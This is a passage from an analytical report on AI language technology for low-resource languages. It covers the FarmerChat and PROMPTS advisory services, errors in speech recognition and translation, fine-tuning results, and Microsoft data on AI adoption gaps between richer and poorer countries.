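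These cases directly support the claim that accuracy influences whom developers serve, but they are few, and the researchers did not choose the services at random. Seven of the eight services operate in India, and all seven offer Hindi. PROMPTS also shows that a determined team can serve a language that existing models handle badly.

In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which is about software that detects harmful posts, researchers and developers in poorer countries reported that they lacked the data, funding and computing power to build models for their own languages. Staff at technology companies reported that their employers were prioritizing large AI models over older methods, despite the large models' weaknesses in low-resource languages. The main obstacle for the researchers and developers was the fixed cost of building a model, so more paying users would help only if someone lent them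 the money to start.

Counts of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, cover many more languages than any set of interviews. But they don't show how many products exist, and some of the models may barely work. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* found that English gained up to 50,000 models in a year. Four of the worst-served African languages, including Wolaytta in Ethiopia and Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four a year on average.

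A combined measure of income, education and internet access predicted how many models a language had, even after controlling for the language's existing text and data. Text and data also predicted the number of models after controlling for the combined measure. This fits the entry condition, in which both the users' wealth and the model's accuracy matter. It doesn't establish causation, because a language with more models may also attract more data.

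Market size does not explain some cases. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have no native speakers, but they also have more models than their numbers of speakers would predict. The likely reasons include European support for minority languages, academic prestige and old texts that are free of copyright. Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language from a television series, in 2013, when Igbo and Somali had none. Many Indigenous languages of the United States and Australia have no models, even though they are spoken in rich countries.

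The interests of the people who do the work help explain such exceptions. *Building Better* (2024) surveyed 81 people who worked on low-resource languages. Among those who wanted to build language technology, 60% were mainly interested in their own languages and 38% in covering as many as possible. Academic rewards give researchers little incentive to cover more languages. Blasi and colleagues found that papers that did so were not cited more often.

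If people tend to build for their own language, it matters where skilled developers live and who can afford to hire them. An African developer told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that many non-profits in poorer places can't match the pay or working conditions at large technology companies. So even when a language has willing users and native speakers with the right skills, those speakers may go to work for firms that build mainly for other markets.

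## Farm and health advisers: building for languages that models handle badly

Non-profit organisations have built AI advisers for farmers in Bihar and pregnant women in rural Kenya. Few firms would choose to serve these groups, because they have little money to spend and speak languages that models handle badly. Foundations and governments have paid for most of this work. FarmerChat and PROMPTS, the two services with the longest public record, show what builders have to add to a general model to make it useful, and what that costs.

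### FarmerChat

Digital Green, a non-profit that had spent years making training videos with farmers, launched FarmerChat on the messaging service Telegram in Kenya in October 2023. It designed the service first for extension agents, advisers who visit farms and often look after more than 1,000 farmers each. Google Translate translated each question into English. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then searched a library of farming guides and wrote an answer from what they found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Google Translate then translated the answer into the user's language. *Farmer.Chat* (2024) reports 8,805 users in Kenya, 6,282 in India, 418 in Nigeria and 105 in Ethiopia after about a year.

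The first version left about a quarter of questions unanswered. In two-thirds of those cases the library didn't contain enough information. Many users also struggled to phrase follow-up questions, so the team added suggested ones to tap, which made up more than 45% of interactions at peak times. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Digital Green later replaced Telegram with an Android app because many rural users found pictures easier than typing or recording. Digital Green also supplemented its own expert-approved material with research databases and live weather data, as Sharma describes in *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India's Farmers*. To cut costs, it moved to a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) explains.

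By June 2026 FarmerChat had given more than 8 million answers to 1.6 million farmers in six countries, according to Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale*. On its *FarmerChat* page, Digital Green advertises advice in any language a farmer speaks, but it counts 16 languages. It puts the cost of an answer at less than four US cents. In India, the service costs 33 rupees per farmer a year, compared with up to 3,300 for advice in person, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. Funders include the Gates Foundation, the German government and the Rockefeller Foundation.

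Farmers get the advice free but pay for mobile data. CGAP, an organisation that works on financial services for poor people, found that users with subsidised data sent more messages and kept using the service longer. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a survey of 450 Kenyan users, found that 51% had been to university or a polytechnic, so the service was not reaching the farmers with the least schooling. Two-thirds of those who remembered their latest question said they had acted on the advice. When the researchers compared these actions with the advice in FarmerChat's records, only 49% matched it fully or partly. The headline figure that 70% of users apply the advice is therefore probably too high.

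### PROMPTS

Jacaranda Health began in 2011 as a maternity clinic in Nairobi. In 2017 it started PROMPTS, a service that texts reminders to pregnant women. The team meant the service to be one-way but accidentally set it up to accept replies, and mothers were soon asking more than 1,000 questions a day. In 2019 Jacaranda added a program that sorted messages by urgency and sent ready-made answers, as Alramamneh recounts in *Technology in support of maternity*.

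Ready-made answers could not cover everything, so in 2024 Jacaranda completed its own language model, UlizaLlama. Jacaranda took the open model Llama 3, trained it further in Swahili, and then trained it on more than a million health questions and answers, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The training data included messages that mothers had sent to PROMPTS. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Google's charitable arm helped pay for the work. Google's charitable arm gave $1.4 million, according to The Standard's *Jacaranda to roll out AI-driven initiatives to improve healthcare systems*.

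Women enrol free in Jacaranda's service at public clinics and write in Swahili or English by ordinary text message, so they don't need a smartphone. Hamilton, in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, reports that 3 million Kenyan women have enrolled, at a cost of 74 cents each. The service receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. The AI answers about 70% and passes the rest to about a dozen clinical staff. At the lower end, that leaves about 3,000 questions a day for staff, or about 250 each. Without the AI, Jacaranda would need about 40 people to answer all 10,000 at the same pace.

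The arrangement depends on the AI recognising urgent messages. If it finds a danger sign, as it does in 7% of messages, it schedules a phone call from a member of staff. It identifies a question's type and urgency correctly 90–93% of the time. Many of its mistakes are probably harmless, but missing a report of bleeding may not be. Alramamneh gives Jacaranda's estimate that the AI makes errors in 30% of cases. Since 30% is also the share of questions that go to staff, it is unclear whether the estimate refers to wrong answers that mothers receive or to questions the AI can't handle.

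PROMPTS covers 23 of Kenya's 47 counties, and a better Swahili model would not remove this limit, the service's main geographical one. It leaves out the dry north, where many families are nomadic and clinics are scarce. In the northern county of Garissa, only 31% of pregnant women make four or more clinic visits, compared with 66% nationally. Jacaranda has instead expanded abroad, launching PROMPTS in Kano, Nigeria, in March 2026 with the health organisation eHealth Africa (2026). The Kano service uses Hausa and English and has a target of 25,000 mothers.

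### What gets lost on the way through English

Translation lets a developer offer many languages without training a model for any of them. Collis and colleagues follow a spoken question through a typical farm adviser. A woman in Embu County, Kenya, asks in Swahili when to plant her beans, and the system takes five steps:

1. A speech recogniser writes down her question in Swahili.
2. A translation program puts it into English.
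3. A language model consults the weather forecast and a planting guide, then writes an answer in English.
4. The translation program puts the answer into Swahili.
5. A speech program reads it to her, five to eight seconds after she asked.

An early mistake can carry through every later step. A Hindi speaker may pronounce the English word "mushroom" as "mushraum". One system transcribed this as "machchharon", which the translation program correctly turned into "mosquitoes". Nothing in the English question looked wrong, so the language model searched for information about mosquitoes, and the farmer got an answer about the wrong subject. Translation programs from Google and Bhashini, India's public language service, also translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money".

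The same kind of mistake could be dangerous in a health service. The Gates Foundation has warned that a model could take a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken to mean that she has "thrown away water", the Associated Press reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026). A nurse who knows the expression would recognise that labour may be starting, but a model given only the English might miss this.

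Even a perfect translation can leave out what the speaker means. Many farmers measure their harvest in bags of rice, but a bag may hold 10 kilos for one farmer and 5 for another, as Loukides (2024) points out in *Generative AI for Farming*. A system that assumes the wrong size will misjudge the harvest by a factor of two. An extension agent would know to ask how much the bag holds. Agents can resolve such misunderstandings in any language, but relying on them brings back the staff shortage that the service was meant to relieve.

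Despite these problems, translating through English gave better answers than having the model write directly in the user's language when Digital Green tested FarmerChat in 2024. *KinyaColBERT* (2025), a paper on searching documents in Kinyarwanda, points out that translation adds time and expense and reduces accuracy. By January 2026, according to Collis and colleagues, leading models could translate and reason in one step for some languages, such as Swahili and Hindi. For Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, performance was often still too poor to offer a service. Donor money had therefore reached people whom firms might ignore, but it reached speakers of the larger languages first.

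### Collecting speech

To close the gap for Gikuyu, Digital Green and two partners, Karya and Gooey.ai, collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers. They validated 76 hours of it and used the result to fine-tune an open speech recogniser from Meta. It became the best Gikuyu recogniser available at the time, but translation programs did much worse with its output. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, people write the marks above its vowels in different ways, and the programs produced very different translations depending on which marks they received.

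For India's larger languages, developers can choose between global and local speech recognisers. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) compared them on 10,934 recordings from FarmerChat users. The table shows word error rates for six of the systems. Sarvam is an Indian company. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Vaani, an Indian project that collects speech, publish their models openly.

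| System | Hindi | Telugu | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 37.9% | 37.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 25.6% | 41.8% | 35.1% |
| Sarvam | 28.7% | 46.5% | 35.8% |
| Vaani | 16.6% | 38.7% | not tested |
| AI4Bharat | 59.8% | not tested | 64.8% |

Farm recordings often have other people talking in the background. Gemini and Azure can separate the voices, and their error rates count only the main speaker's words, which gives them an advantage. Without this step, Gemini's error rate in Hindi was 53.5%.

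A word error rate treats every word alike, but a farm adviser can do without some words more easily than others. One recogniser turned "gehun" (wheat) into "gaon" (village). Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore gave each word a weight, from 1 for general vocabulary to 4 for crops, pests and farming practices:

weighted error rate = total weight of the errors ÷ total weight of the words spoken

If a farmer asks a five-word question about wheat and the speech recogniser gets only "wheat" wrong, the ordinary error rate is 20% (1 ÷ 5). If "wheat" counts as four words, the weighted rate is 50% (4 ÷ 8), which better reflects how much the mistake affects the answer.

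In Hindi, Vaani's weighted error rate was 14.4%, compared with 24.5% for Google Speech-to-Text, although the two were almost equal on the ordinary measure. Gemini did slightly better than Vaani, at 13.3%. In Odia, Sarvam nearly matched Azure on the ordinary measure but did much worse on the weighted one (43.3% against 29.8%). Local models were not always good, but an open model built on local speech could compete with the largest companies' products. Google, Microsoft and the local developers have all had time to improve their systems since these tests.

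### Fine-tuning on local facts

General models tend to give farmers general advice, such as to apply fertiliser appropriately. Digital Green wanted answers that included an amount and a date. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green's team broke experts' answers to 11,966 questions from Bihar into 110,723 separate facts, about nine per answer, and fine-tuned models to produce such facts. A second model then turned the facts into a friendly reply and added safety advice.

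The team scored each model on recall, the share of the expert's facts that the model gave, and precision, the share of the model's facts that were also in the expert's answer.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.6% | 62.2% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned | 50.3% | 53.3% | 0.15 |

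After fine-tuning on experts' data, GPT-4o Mini gave between four and five of the nine facts in an average expert answer, up from two or three. Its precision fell because it also gave more facts that the expert had not mentioned, though these were not necessarily wrong. Agronomists who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the fine-tuned model's answer in 203 of 308 comparisons. Both versions of GPT-4o Mini cost 85% less than GPT-4 because the model is smaller, and the version without fine-tuning did about as well as GPT-4 on this test.

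Fine-tuning barely helped the smallest open model, Llama 3 8B, whose recall rose from 13.4% to 15.1%, perhaps because the model was too small. Machine-generated text could not easily replace the experts' work. When the team added it to the experts' answers, for a total of about 62,000 training examples, GPT-4o Mini's recall fell to 23.6%, lower than without fine-tuning. It recovered to 43.8% with 130,000 examples.

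These comparisons don't show whether a local model can beat today's best general ones. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and Gemini already came fairly close to the fine-tuned model without local training. In tests by Collis and colleagues, agronomists rated several general models very highly on 114 farming questions in English, with no significant differences between them. Collis and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 improved substantially in some low-resource languages, while open models remained well behind. Since then, the best general models have nearly closed the gap between Swahili and English on exam questions.

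The experts' facts also improved the larger GPT-4o, which reached the study's highest recall, 58.7%, with the biggest training set. A small open model still has advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. Jacaranda Health designed UlizaLlama so that an organisation with a small budget can run it on its own servers, which keeps patients' messages private.

### Paying for data that everyone can use

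The five farm advisers that Collis and colleagues studied all needed speech data, farming guides and test questions, and the teams duplicated much of this work. Suppose a set of recordings costs $300,000 and would be worth $60,000 to each of ten services. The recordings are worth twice what they cost, but no single service gains enough to pay for them, and each would rather wait for another to do it. A government or foundation can pay once and let all ten use the result. Collis and colleagues make this case for funding better language technology and models with more knowledge of small farms, which may attract too little private investment because their commercial value is low.

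Sharing has already saved some work. The charity Opportunity International developed its farm adviser much faster after partnering with Gooey.ai, which could reuse parts of what it had built with Digital Green. But HelpMum, a Nigerian maternal-health organisation, kept its fine-tuned versions of a freely available Llama model proprietary, according to *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026).

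Several older efforts, such as Masakhane for African languages, treat language technology as a shared good. FarmerChat has used Bhashini's translation and speech services alongside those of Google and Microsoft, and AI4Bharat releases models that anyone can download. Public support doesn't ensure that these tools are good enough for a particular job. Collis and colleagues rank Bhashini's translation among the best available, even though it confused paddy with money. AI4Bharat's speech recogniser got more than half the words wrong in the farm recordings.

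All three joined a larger effort that the Gates Foundation announced on 21 September 2026. Its 60 initial signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank Group and Digital Green. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in today's models to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. The foundation's statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, commits them to work on openly licensed language data, benchmarks that track progress, models and applications that any developer can use, and safeguards for privacy, consent and communities' control of their data.

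The signatories did not promise specific sums or set individual targets. Each will contribute its own resources and expertise, and they will work out the coalition's structure and governance over the following year, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). A week earlier, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but it did not say how much would go to language data.

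Outsiders will be able to check some of the promises by late 2027. The coalition should have a governing structure by then, and outsiders could count the datasets it has released, read their licences, and see whether the AI companies among the signatories publish scores on the shared benchmarks for a wider range of languages. The 2031 goal is harder to judge because the statement does not list the languages or define how well a tool must work. A tool that turns "mushroom" into "mosquitoes" could still count as available in Hindi. Scores on public tests can also be unreliable, because the questions may have been in a model's training data. Collis and colleagues kept their 114 questions private for this reason.

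### Doubts about donors and shared data

Shared data can benefit companies more than the people who provided it. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who heads the Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was to train on language data scraped from the internet. The September statement calls for consent and for communities to benefit through local ownership, training and research. But an open licence usually lets a rich company use a farmer's recordings on the same terms as a local start-up, without paying the farmer or the organisation that collected them. A stricter licence could require large firms to pay, but then the data would no longer be free for every developer to use.

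Donors can also withdraw. Kenya lost as much as half its maternal and newborn health funding in 2025 after foreign aid cuts, as Otieno (2026) reports in *Kenya loses half of maternal health funding in 2025*. PROMPTS is cheap, at about $2.2 million for 3 million mothers, and the Mulago Foundation predicts on its *Jacaranda Health* page that African governments will pay for it. Kenya's government has endorsed a national expansion, but that doesn't guarantee funding. The service tells women when to go to a clinic, so it loses much of its value if the clinic has no staff. Collis and colleagues warn that maintaining shared data and software often costs more than projects can afford, and they would rather see funders fully support a few shared resources than many half-finished ones.

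Finally, a better general model may overtake a local model soon after donors have paid for the local one. Money spent on training a model is more exposed to this risk than money spent on recordings, checked facts and test questions, which developers can reuse with the next model. A general model that handles Gikuyu well would make the fine-tuned recogniser obsolete, but developers could still use the farmers' recordings to train the general model or test how well it handles the farmers' speech.

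## AI use in countries with low-resource languages

FarmerChat and PROMPTS together reach a few million people, while anyone with a phone and an internet connection can open a general chatbot. If poor accuracy keeps people away from AI, people in countries with low-resource languages should use chatbots less than people in otherwise similar countries. Microsoft has data to check this for most of the world. It estimates each country's AI user share, the percentage of working-age people (15 to 64) who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

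The estimate starts with anonymised usage data from Microsoft's software. On Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, the company's chief data scientist said that his team then adjusts for internet access and for the mix of phones and PCs. These adjustments matter most in poor countries. If one adult in ten has a Windows computer and 30% of those adults use a chatbot, Microsoft can observe AI users who make up 3% of adults. It has to estimate use among the other 90%, many of whom have only a phone.

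### Comparing 147 economies

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, sorts languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mainly by the amount of web text in each, and classifies each country by its dominant national language. In 2025 the AI user share averaged 9.9% in countries with low-resource languages and 21.3% in the rest, up from 8.5% and 17.2% a year earlier.

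Countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer, with less electricity and fewer people online, so the raw difference shows little about language. To separate the two, the researchers gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource group in income per person, electricity, internet access and age structure. They estimated the probability p that a country with those characteristics would have a low-resource language. The standard weight for a comparison country is then:

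weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A poor country with patchy electricity might have a p of 0.8 and a weight of 4. A rich one might have a p of 0.02 and a weight of about 0.02, so the poor country counts roughly 200 times as much. The researchers then fitted a regression to the weighted data to adjust for any remaining differences in the four characteristics.

Without the language disadvantage, AI use in the low-resource group would be an estimated 12.1% instead of 10.0%. The gap of 2.1 points is about a fifth of the group's current level (95% interval from 4% to 38%), and less than a fifth of the raw difference of 11.4 points. Most of the raw difference is therefore associated with income, infrastructure and age.

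### How much weight the two-point gap can bear

The researchers estimated the gap in four ways:

| Method | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting with a separate correction | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Weighted regression (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |

Two of the intervals barely include zero. The similarity of the four estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all use the same countries and adjust for the same four characteristics. If literacy, the price of mobile data or government policy explains part of the gap, all four estimates will wrongly include that part in the effect of language.

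The comparison also relies on few countries. When some observations count much more than others, statisticians describe the information they hold with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The comparison group had an effective sample size of about 21 countries, so a few wrong labels could change the result. Effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, so three countries with weights of 4, 1 and 1 count as two equally weighted ones (6² ÷ 18 = 2).

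Several of the country labels are questionable. Chad and Benin count as high-resource because French is an official language, although many of their people don't speak it well. Yet Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also official, counts as low-resource. Kenya counts as high-resource and neighbouring Tanzania as low-resource, although Swahili is widely spoken in both. The researchers list Indonesian as a mid-resource language but label Indonesia a low-resource country.

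Random mistakes in classifying countries usually make a real gap look smaller, because each group then contains countries that belong in the other. The researchers also report that other classifications gave similar or larger gaps. But the mistakes may not be random. The comparison countries with the most weight are probably poor, and many of the poor countries labelled high-resource are former colonies that kept French or English as an official language. The estimate may therefore partly reflect differences in schooling and administration between those countries and others, as well as how well models handle the languages people speak.

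The study does not show whether the gap is growing. Separate estimates were 1.2 points in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025, but a direct test estimated the change at only 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. The change could therefore be nearly as large as the gap itself. Both years also came before much of the recent improvement in models' accuracy with Swahili and Yoruba. If low accuracy is the main thing limiting AI use, the gap should have started to shrink by now, and repeating the analysis with 2026 data would test this better than the original did.

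The researchers' comparison supports the claim that countries with low-resource languages use AI somewhat less than their income and infrastructure would predict. This is weaker than their conclusion that language is an independent cause of the gap and that better training data is the only solution. The comparison can't show that better training data would remove the difference.

### Switching to English

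These figures do not distinguish between a Tanzanian who asks a chatbot for help in English and one who asks in Swahili. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examines which languages people use, based on 686,722 conversations between Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories from April to September 2024. The researchers included up to 250 users per country, so that large countries would not dominate the sample, and used software to identify the language of each conversation.

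The researchers then compared the share of Copilot users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users was generally smaller, so many people who could have used English chose another language. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users was larger.

People generally used AI more in the languages that models handled better. Daepp and Slaughter averaged the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, the set of translated exam questions on which models did so badly in Swahili in early 2025. The average was 64.6 for European and American languages, 58.1 for Asian and Pacific ones and 41.3 for African ones. Languages that scored below about 65 were rarely used, typically less than a hundredth as often as English. This was true even of Arabic, and African languages were hardly used at all. Above 65, use generally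 rose with the score.

The figure of 65 comes from a smooth curve drawn through a few dozen languages, and the study doesn't establish it as the score at which a language becomes good enough to use. The languages above it are mostly European, and their speakers also tend to have higher incomes, suitable keyboards and plenty of other software in their language. Any of these could explain the pattern, so Daepp and Slaughter call their study descriptive.

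The sample is also limited to people with at least five conversations. It excludes, for example, someone who tried Amharic twice, got nonsense and gave up, so the figures can't measure how many people stopped using the model because of poor accuracy.

Schoolwork may also explain some of the use of English. It was the most common purpose in two-thirds of countries, and tended to be more common in poorer ones (a correlation of −0.64 with income per person). Leisure use tended to be more common in richer countries (0.69). In many African countries, secondary schools and universities teach in English. A student there may write to a chatbot in English because the assignment is in English, and would still do so even if the chatbot's Yoruba were perfect.

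Researchers can now separate these explanations because models have improved. Even a small open model now scores about 74 in Arabic on a shorter version of the same test. The share of Arabic conversations should have risen sharply since 2024 if low accuracy was the obstacle, but changed much less if the cause was schoolwork, keyboards or habit. Daepp and Slaughter suggest a study of this kind, treating the release of each improved model as a natural experiment.

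### Demand that usage records miss

Switching to English matters for the 2021 argument because developers look at usage records when they decide which languages to support. If speakers of a language either use AI in English or don't use it at all, the records will show almost no demand for that language, however many people would like to use AI in it. No study has measured how often this misleads developers, but the error could be large.

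Suppose a million people with phones speak a language that a chatbot handles badly:

| Group | People | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot in their own language | 3,000 | 3,000 users of the language |
| Use it in English but would prefer their own language | 40,000 | 40,000 users of English |
| Use it in English and are happy to | 20,000 | 20,000 users of English |
| Don't use it but would if it worked in their language | 200,000 | nothing |
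| Wouldn't use it in any language | 737,000 | nothing |

In this invented case, 243,000 people want to use the chatbot in their own language, but only 3,000 of them appear in the records. The developer would also overestimate how well the product serves English speakers, because two-thirds of its English users in this group would rather write in another language.

Jacaranda Health found hidden demand by accident, when mothers began replying to its reminders with questions. A developer can also look for it by asking users which language they prefer, or by comparing usage with the languages people speak, as Daepp and Slaughter did. Offering the language for a few months would be a stronger test, but the developer has to pay to improve support for it before learning whether anyone wants it.

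Some of the apparent demand may not exist. People who say they would prefer their own language may still write to a chatbot in English, because they need an English letter or want to practise. Better records would correct a mistake about the size of the market, but a developer who knows about the 243,000 may still decide that they have too little money to be worth serving.

### Is the gap between rich and poor countries growing?

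Microsoft publishes the share of people who use AI in the Global North and Global South, roughly the world's richer and poorer countries. These groups differ from the language groups, since the Global South usually includes Spanish-speaking Latin America, but the figures cover a longer period than the language study.

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from a Chinese press report on Microsoft's September update, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). A report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) gives the same figures for the North and the world, but the two reports differ on the United Arab Emirates (70.1% and 73.3%), so the second-quarter figures are a little less reliable than the others.

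| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew by more than a quarter in percentage points, while the ratio hardly changed. Use grew at similar rates, 26% in the North and 24% in the South, but the North started from a higher level and so gained more points. Microsoft reported that adoption in early 2026 grew more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

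The gap in percentage points between North and South is growing, but the ratio has changed little. If every user gains about the same amount, the gap in points shows how many more people per hundred benefit in the North. The ratio is better for judging whether the South is falling behind in relative terms. The gap in points can't grow forever, because use in the North can't exceed 100%. If use in the South keeps growing at its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach the North's early-2025 level in about the second half of 2028, more than three years later.

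The averages imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South. About two-thirds of the people who started using AI between early 2025 and mid-2026 therefore live there, as do more than two-thirds of all users. A developer who wanted the most users would already be looking at the South, though one who wanted the most revenue might not.

Much of the gap in AI use comes from differences in internet access. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South are online. Dividing AI use by internet access gives about 31 AI users per 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.8 for the whole population. If the South had the North's internet access and its online population used AI at its current rate, the gap would be about half as large. This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft uses internet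 access to produce its AI figures.

Fewer people in the South also have access to electricity (88.9%, compared with 98.1%) and basic digital skills (48.2%, compared with 70.1%). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists similar obstacles and adds weak management and institutions. A model that worked better in Hausa would remove none of these obstacles, though it might give people more reason to pay for a phone or a data plan.

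### Did better Japanese and Korean bring in more users?

Microsoft says better models in local languages helped to drive the growth in AI use in Asia. In Japan, the share of people using AI rose by 3.4 percentage points to 22.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and reached 24.7% in the second. In South Korea, it rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later.

Models improved in both Japanese and Korean. On a standard set of exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. On Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100.

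The timing is less convincing. Microsoft reports that GPT-4o had already removed more than half of the Japanese gap by August 2024, well over a year before the surge in Japan. In South Korea, the new model became available to everyone in April 2025, the same month its pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, spread across Korean social media. The usage figures don't separate people who came for the pictures from people who came for the better Korean. GPT-5 followed in August, while the government was setting up a national AI committee and bringing AI into schools and public services. Microsoft lists the better Korean, the pictures and the government's policies as causes, but cannot tell how much each contributed.

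The share of people using AI rose by 3.8 percentage points in Ireland in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than in Japan. Better language support can't explain Ireland's rise, because the Irish mostly use chatbots in English. But relative to its starting level, Japan's share grew about twice as fast as Ireland's (18% against 9%), so something extra may have contributed in Japan. Models' improved Japanese is a reasonable candidate, as are the new national policies and wider choice of AI products that Microsoft also mentions.

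Japan and South Korea are poor guides to the languages at issue in the 2021 argument. The Microsoft language study classes Japanese as high-resource and Korean as medium-resource, and both countries are rich, with fast internet connections nearly everywhere. Their experience suggests that models that handle the local language better can attract users when there are few other barriers.

The 15 countries where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 give mixed evidence about poorer countries. They include Mongolia (32%) and Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia (about 25% each), compared with a world average of 18%. The language study labels all four low-resource. Use in Thailand grew by 36%, but even after a further rise, only 13.4% of its working-age people used AI in mid-2026, according to InfoQuest. None of the 15 countries is in Africa, although Anthropic's models improved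 most on exam questions in Yoruba and Swahili. If better performance in local languages were enough to produce fast growth, it would be likely in Nigeria, Kenya or Tanzania, where these languages are spoken.

### ChatGPT and Claude in poorer countries

Microsoft's figures are estimates for all AI products together, while OpenAI and Anthropic can count their own users directly. The two companies' findings appear more hopeful. Daepp and Slaughter cite a 2025 study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that use grew dramatically in low- and middle-income countries within a year. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 Economic Index report, which found considerable growth in such countries, though rich countries still had the highest rates of use.

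AI use can grow faster in poor countries than in rich ones even as the gap between them widens. Suppose use rises from 2% to 8% in a poor country and from 30% to 40% in a rich one. Use quadruples in the poor country and grows by a third in the rich one, but the gap widens from 28 percentage points to 32. Poor countries did start from a low level of use. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, according to research by Liu and Wang that Daepp and Slaughter cite.

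In Microsoft's figures, however, AI use has not grown faster in the South than in the North, even proportionally, except in the second quarter of 2026, when the difference was small enough that it could be due to rounding. The sources may disagree because they group countries differently, since an average that includes China and India can hide rapid growth in the poorest countries. They may also disagree because they cover different products. A company's own count can rise when people switch from a competitor, which doesn't increase total use.

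Each company's data also covers a different mix of users. Daepp and Slaughter note that people use ChatGPT largely for writing and Claude most often for programming. A country with few programmers will therefore rank low in Anthropic's data even if many of its people use another chatbot. Demand from speakers of low-resource languages is probably hardest to see in the records of a company that sells mainly to software developers.

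American companies' data also leave out DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a free chatbot. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. It attributes this to the price, to users not needing a credit card, and to promotion through partners such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, rather than to better performance in African languages. The language study did not adjust for any of these factors, which could easily differ enough between two equally poor countries to produce a gap of two points.

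## Field trials: who gains when poorer users get the tools

People who use AI more do not necessarily earn more, learn more or stay healthier. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare them with similar people who did not get the tool. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool by lottery, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Firms sometimes create a similar comparison by accident when they improve a product in some countries before others.

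### What better translation was worth on eBay

The clearest measure of the value of better language quality predates chatbots. In 2014 the shopping site eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system, starting with English and Spanish (MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node, *When machine learning packs an economic punch*). The new translations were about 7% more accurate, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, estimate that the change increased exports on the site by 10.9%.

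To separate the effect of translation from eBay's general growth, the researchers compared US exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with US exports to other countries:

effect = (growth factor for Spanish-speaking Latin America ÷ growth factor elsewhere) − 1

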